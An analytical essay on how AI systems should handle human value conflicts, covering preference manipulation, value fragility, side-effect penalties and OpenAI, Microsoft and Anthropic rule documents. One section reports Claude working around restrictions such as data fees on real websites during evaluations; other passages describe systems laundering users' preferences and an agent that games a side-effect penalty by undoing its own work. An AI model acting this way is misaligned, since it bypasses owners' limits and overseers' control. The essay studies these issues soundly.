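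Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is an untouched set of original wishes to protect. People form preferences through what they do and the tools they use, and even the way a question is asked can change the answer. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how wishes develop, so that people base changes on facts, endorse them on reflection and are protected from manipulation. This is more flexible than ParetoUD, but a system that can influence wishes may also be able to influence what people endorse on reflection.

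The owners of a system may have their own reasons to steer people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for what happens when a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. A concert promoter could do this to the residents who love quiet, then point to full houses as proof that the town loves music. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI agents that keep a record of a person's values, which the person can inspect and challenge. But it lists as an open question how to reliably distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation.

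Evidence from real conversations suggests that users' approval is a poor safeguard. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for this. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so training on these ratings may reward the wrong behaviour. The study mostly measured potential harm, though some users did later regret sending messages that Claude had written for them. The ratings may also partly reflect a real wish to defer to Claude.

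The same problems can undermine consent. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or write a public comment that misstates their view. In each case, officials might wrongly count the person as a supporter.

### When new conditions empty a value of its meaning

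An AI system can undermine what people value without changing anyone's mind. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with you. Most people think not, and most also object to brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI system might be able to, in which case the conversation would be brainwashing.

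People would still say that a short conversation is harmless. A system that relied on this answer would have permission to do something they would hate. The freedom to talk to anyone is compatible with people making up their own minds only while talk has limited power to persuade. Armstrong concludes that a system cannot rely only on the preferences people state or show in their choices, though he grants that nobody knows how hard such persuasion would be.

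Political change can have a similar effect. A slide in Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but "underdefined". One person could then hold all three loyalties without much strain. When Yugoslavia broke up and Croatia fought for independence, that person had to choose between them, but had no existing order of priority to follow because they had never needed to rank them.

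A technological fix could leave people with a value they can no longer act on. Suppose a mountain village prides itself on sheltering stranded travellers, and an AI system makes the roads so safe that nobody is ever stranded. The result is perfect if measured by the number of travellers left in the cold, but the villagers, who value hospitality as much as ever, have nobody to welcome. Whether they have lost anything depends on why they valued it. Firefighters do not regret a year without fires, because they care about people's safety. But if the villagers also valued the evenings with strangers, they have lost something that this number doesn't measure.

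The system could ask the villagers what hospitality should mean now. But Armstrong warns in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* that designers often define preferences through a procedure, such as a series of questions, that an AI system can easily manipulate. He also imagines a fairly altruistic being that improves itself in perfectly rational steps and ends up destroying all life. People who approve each small change may reach a result they would have rejected at the start.

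### What restructuring puts at risk

Some changes are irreversible. The groups in the toy case can renegotiate their concert timetable every year, but they cannot easily bring back a market once the traders have gone. Suppose the arrangement will last 20 years and there is an even chance that the market matters as much as the table assumes. Rebuilding at once gives an average of 14 points a year, or 280 in total, and keeping the compromise throughout gives 240. If the town keeps the compromise for one year, finds out how much the market matters and then decides, it can expect 297 points. The case for waiting depends on the change being permanent. If the town could undo the hall at no cost, it would do slightly better to build first and find out afterwards, with an expected 299 points.

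Another risk is that the score leaves out something people value. A model cannot distinguish the goal its designers wrote down from the aim behind it, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when resources are limited and a system's goal omits some of the things a person values. They identified conditions under which a system that pursues such a goal indefinitely can make the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The system can take resources from anything outside the score without losing points. It would have no reason to stop at the market if the playground and the library could also make room for a better hall. They also found that the person can do better by updating the goal over time.

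Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, found that even a goal that takes account of everything a person values can lead to disaster if it gets some of it wrong. In their simplest example, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A system that agreed with them about the first three but rated the crash at 1.0 would cause the crash, despite being right about 75% of the outcomes.

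Ten switches would give 1,024 outcomes. If people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong rating could be enough for disaster, but if they consider 100 of them perfect, a system can get up to 100 ratings wrong and still not be certain to choose the worst one. So an imperfect system is safer for people who would be happy with many outcomes. These worst-case results show that a disastrous goal could pass a test, but not that training would produce one. One proposed safeguard is a *quantilizer*, a system that chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

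Restructuring can also give power to whoever directs the system. *Intent alignment without moral alignment* compares a child's foam sword with the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan. Both did what their users intended and helped them achieve their goals at someone else's expense. A system that does exactly what its operator wants could settle a value conflict in the same way. It could also affect a bargain without being used. If the concertgoers controlled the system and could impose their 10-point option, they would have no reason to accept a compromise worth 6.

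In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith argues that this would be a danger even if no AI had strange goals. If any small difference in values led to disaster once someone had unlimited power, most people would be a danger to one another too. People live together partly because laws, rivals and other limits stop any one of them from taking control. He therefore sees AI alignment partly as a problem about the balance of power, but he doesn't think spreading power among many AI systems would be enough if none of them cared about people.

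People might also lose the habit of negotiating. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that diverse societies stay together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, without needing to agree on fundamental values. If AI systems removed most conflicts for a generation, people would have little practice at negotiating when they faced a conflict that no technology could remove, such as two religions claiming the same shrine.

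This is a conjecture, and people can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who navigate by satellite and can no longer steer by the stars. Negotiation may be different, because people often learn from it what others care about and sometimes what they want themselves. Sharma and colleagues also cite Kulveit and others' (2025) broader argument that as AI takes over more work in the economy and culture, people will be less able to keep them in line with human values.

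### The case for restructuring

A rule against restructuring would also harm people. If the new hall did no harm to the market, the town would lose 6 points every year it kept the compromise. In other conflicts, delay can do far more harm than a few noisy evenings. Once surgeons had anaesthesia, negotiating a fair balance between pain and treatment would have left patients in needless pain. People who suffer because nobody looked for a better option are easy to overlook, since they may never learn that one was possible.

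Compromise can also entrench injustice. Leibo and colleagues mention the desegregation of American schools after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which the federal government enforced against people who still disagreed with it. A mediator who looked for terms that both sides would accept might have left many schools segregated. People's existing wishes are also not always a fair starting point. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work or how readily they speak up for themselves. A woman whose upbringing taught her to expect little may ask for little, and a mediator who accepts her request without questioning it will help to preserve the inequality.

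These are good reasons to overrule some people's wishes, but they do not show that an AI system should decide when to do it. In the school case, Black families had asked for the change, judges published their reasons, and officials answerable to voters enforced the ruling. An AI system that redesigned a town because it calculated that this would be fairer would have none of these safeguards unless someone built them in.

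A ban on all influence would also go too far. Carroll and colleagues note that teaching assistants and therapy chatbots are largely meant to change people. Mediators also influence people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* tests whether AI mediators can manage the parties' emotions better than human mediators and help the parties achieve greater joint gains. Calming two angry people so they can consider an offer is very different from making one want what the other wants, although both change how people feel.

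The strongest argument for using a powerful system is that it may find options that everyone would welcome. Mary Parker Follett had to notice the window in the next room herself, whereas an AI system could compare thousands of designs for the town square. One of them might put the hall behind the station and leave the market where it was, which both groups would prefer to their compromise. But that design would get 18 points under the system's original scoring, the same as the hall that destroyed the market, so the system would have to ask the residents which one to build.

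## How AI systems handle value conflicts now, and the limits set on them

Researchers have tested language models on hundreds of thousands of invented value conflicts to see which value each model favours. Most of these tests score a model on which side it takes, so they cannot show whether it would choose to remove the conflict or to help people agree. AI companies have begun to write down what a model should do when it notices an option nobody asked for.

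### Tests that make a model pick a side

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 generated scenarios, each of which sets two principles against each other. For instance, a shop owner might ask for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer districts, which sets profit against fairness. The paper compares which principles the models put first and looks for violations of *model specifications*, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the models disagreed most.

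The researchers mainly blame the documents, in which some principles contradict each other and others can be read in several ways. In the October 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged one such conflict, between empowering a user and preventing harm. It told models to obey the user except on certain categories of request, which they should refuse or answer more safely. Poor drafting may not be the only cause, though, because models can disagree and break rules in hard cases even when the rules are clear.

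ConflictScope, a tool that Andy Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a list of values and writes scenarios in which two of them clash. It then tests whether each model behaves differently when it chooses between two courses of action than when it replies in its own words to another model playing the user. When they replied freely, models gave less weight to protective values such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones such as the user's freedom to choose. Including a detailed order of priorities in their instructions brought their behaviour 14% closer to the ranking the researchers wanted. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews this and similar work and concludes that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. A multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor guide to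 what an agent would do with real tools.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used only forced choices. They offered models pairs of outcomes and fitted a *Thurstonian model* to the answers. It assumes that each outcome has an average value plus some random variation, and that the language model picks whichever is higher at that moment. If the averages are *a* and *b* and the standard deviations are *s* and *t*, then

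Probability of choosing A = Φ((*a* − *b*)/√(*s*² + *t*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a language model values concerts in a town square 1 point above quiet evenings, and both standard deviations are 1. It will choose the concerts 76% of the time. Another language model could give exactly the same answers and yet prefer a soundproof hall to either, but the test would not reveal this because it never offers the hall.

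A model replying in free text can propose a third option, but ConflictScope still scores the reply by which of the two values it supports. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* deals with a different conflict, in which a model can preserve its assigned goal only by doing harm. That conflict is closer to the choice an agent would face if it could improve its score by destroying a street market.

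Researchers could directly test whether an AI agent consults people before changing their surroundings by giving it a dispute to settle and tools for doing both. They could count how often it asked first, then repeat the test with slower replies or more powerful tools. The Habermas Machine experiments did not test this, because that system could only draft statements.

### What Claude did when it met a restriction

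Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction, such as a fee for data, instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, although some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

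A restriction usually protects something somebody values. A fee for using data, for example, may pay for collecting it. An AI agent that treats the fee as an obstacle might treat a resident's objection to a building plan the same way.

But that is a guess, and the cases are only indirect evidence about value conflicts. Claude was trying to complete tasks, and nobody had asked it to settle a dispute involving the site's owner. Anthropic was collecting examples of unwanted behaviour, so we cannot tell from the report how often Claude met a restriction and stopped. Anthropic also did not set up the cases to compare working around a restriction with asking the owner for access.

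### Three sets of written rules

Suppose a town council has an AI agent that books concerts in the main square, where some residents want quiet evenings. The council asked it only for a timetable, but the agent finds an empty warehouse by the station and works out that it could move every concert there.

Under OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, the agent should suggest the warehouse and wait. The company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 so that its models could use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). But that judgement has to serve what people intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that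 a model should check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want. It may help them think about the decision, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as the decision itself. The Spec warns that a model which privately decides what people really want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

Microsoft published a draft code for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. The code is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main requirements for agents, listed in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), are that they have no more access than they need, show people any lasting operation before running it, and stop at an agreed point until somebody authorises them to continue. If a model can complete its task only by meaningfully violating the code,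 it must fail the task. The booking agent would therefore have to show the council its plan for the warehouse. If it could get the building only by hiding the plan from the council's auditors, it would have to leave the concerts where they were.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version gives the highest priority to safety, which chiefly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic also asks Claude to take seriously the views of people who would object to its actions, and to be careful, as a newcomer, about remaking or overriding what it finds in the world. Claude should therefore suggest the warehouse too, and consider the people who live next to it.

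The three companies' rules differ more when the person in charge approves a plan and other people object. Suppose a concert promoter tells its agent to go ahead with the warehouse, but the families next door want it to stop. Microsoft ranks its own code first, then the policies of the *operator* (the business that deploys the model), then the user's preferences. OpenAI has a similar chain of command. Neither ranking includes the families. Under Microsoft's draft, content from files and websites has no authority by default, which helps protect the agent from prompt injection but also means that a complaint on the families' website would have no authority.

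The families do have some protection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected, but this is weaker than a right to be asked. The revision also made controlling side effects a *user-level* principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, but also reports Claude Opus's view that it changes little in practice because users could already permit side effects. Anthropic's constitution gives outsiders more attention, but leaves Claude to decide how much their objections should count.

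A chain of command determines whose instructions an agent follows, but many value conflicts involve people who have given it no instructions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so a model does not learn from them how to handle difficult cases. The promoter's warehouse would have been a better example.

All three documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Microsoft was not using its draft in training at the time of publication, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

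### What the safeguards cost

An agent could ask everyone affected before it acts, but this works less well as the number of people who have to agree grows. Suppose a plan would benefit everyone, but each resident has a 2% chance of refusing, perhaps because they misunderstand it or hope for a payment. All 50 residents of a street would agree about 36% of the time. If 400 residents had to agree, the chance would fall to about 3 in 10,000. A majority vote would avoid this problem, but it would also let most of the town approve a warehouse that makes a few families miserable.

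Questions take up people's time as well, and someone who gets dozens a day may say yes without reading them, so it makes sense for an agent to ask only about decisions that matter. Cornelißen describes an example from the Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first when a payee's bank details have changed.

A second safeguard is to prefer steps that people can undo. The council could hold one concert in the warehouse before signing a lease, which would cost little and might show that the bass carries to the nearest bedrooms. Other fixes are hard to try on a small scale. A storm surge barrier, for example, protects nobody until it is complete. Some harms appear too slowly for a trial to detect. The Eastern Scheldt has been losing its tidal flats over decades, so engineers would have learned little about the loss from a year's trial of reduced tides.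 Many small steps can also add up to a permanent change. If the agent moves one more concert each month, the council can reverse any single move, but the cafés around the square may have closed by the end of the year.

Designers can also subtract points from a system's score for each change it makes beyond its task, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In the toy case with the town square, the compromise scores 12 and a concert hall scores 18, whether it is built in the square, where it destroys the market, or behind the station. Suppose the compromise changes nothing else, the hall in the square changes 10 things, and the designers subtract *w* points for each change. To stop the hall in the square from beating the compromise, *w* must be at least 0.6. If the hall behind the station changes 8 things, *w* must also be below 0.75, or the system will reject that hall too.

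| Penalty per change (*w*) | Compromise | Hall in the square (10 changes) | Hall behind the station (8 changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 11 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

If the hall behind the station needed new roads and changed 12 things, *w* would have to be below 0.5 to allow it. No penalty could then permit the welcome hall and block the harmful one, because the penalty counts every change, whether or not people mind it.

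The system might also undo its own good work. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the designers penalise any difference from what would have happened without the agent, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. With the same kind of penalty, an agent rewarded for ending a feud between neighbours could restart the feud afterwards.

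Finally, developers can leave the decision to people. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all insist on some form of human control, but people can have less control in practice than on paper. Hennis distinguishes stated from exercised oversight and doubts that a company's document can close the gap. For example, if an agent drafts 50 plans a week and the council has time to study two, whoever picks those two has much influence over the decision. The council could ask for a random sample of the rejected plans, or have someone else choose, but either would take time the agent was supposed to save. The person with the final say may also be a party to the dispute, like the promoter.

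### Whether a strict rule forbids too much

A rule against building without permission would block both the hall behind the station, which would gain the town 6 points, and the hall in the square, which would lose it 2 once the market is counted. An agent that built without asking would do more good than harm on average if more than a quarter of its halls were like the one behind the station. If a bad hall lost the town 100 points instead of 2, more than 94% of the halls would have to be good ones. The case for a strict rule is therefore much stronger where a mistake could be disastrous.

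A rule can forbid an agent to act but still let it make suggestions. If the agent may propose the hall but not build it, the town can still have the hall and loses only the time it takes to decide. This answers much of the objection. However, people may reject a good suggestion, and under Microsoft's requirement an agent must still fail a task if it can't achieve a welcome result without violating the code.

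Strict rules are also easier to check. Hennis lists stopping at an agreed point among the behaviours specific enough to test, and a tester can see whether an agent carried on past it. It is much harder to test whether an agent used good judgement about the families next to the warehouse. Anthropic explains in the constitution that it generally prefers judgement because rules can't cover every situation, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

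Waiting for permission can do harm in an emergency. If the agent detects smoke in the warehouse during a concert, it should not have to ask a councillor before sounding the alarm. The council can decide in advance what the agent may do without asking in many such cases, much as a patient consents before an operation to what the surgeon may do if something goes wrong.
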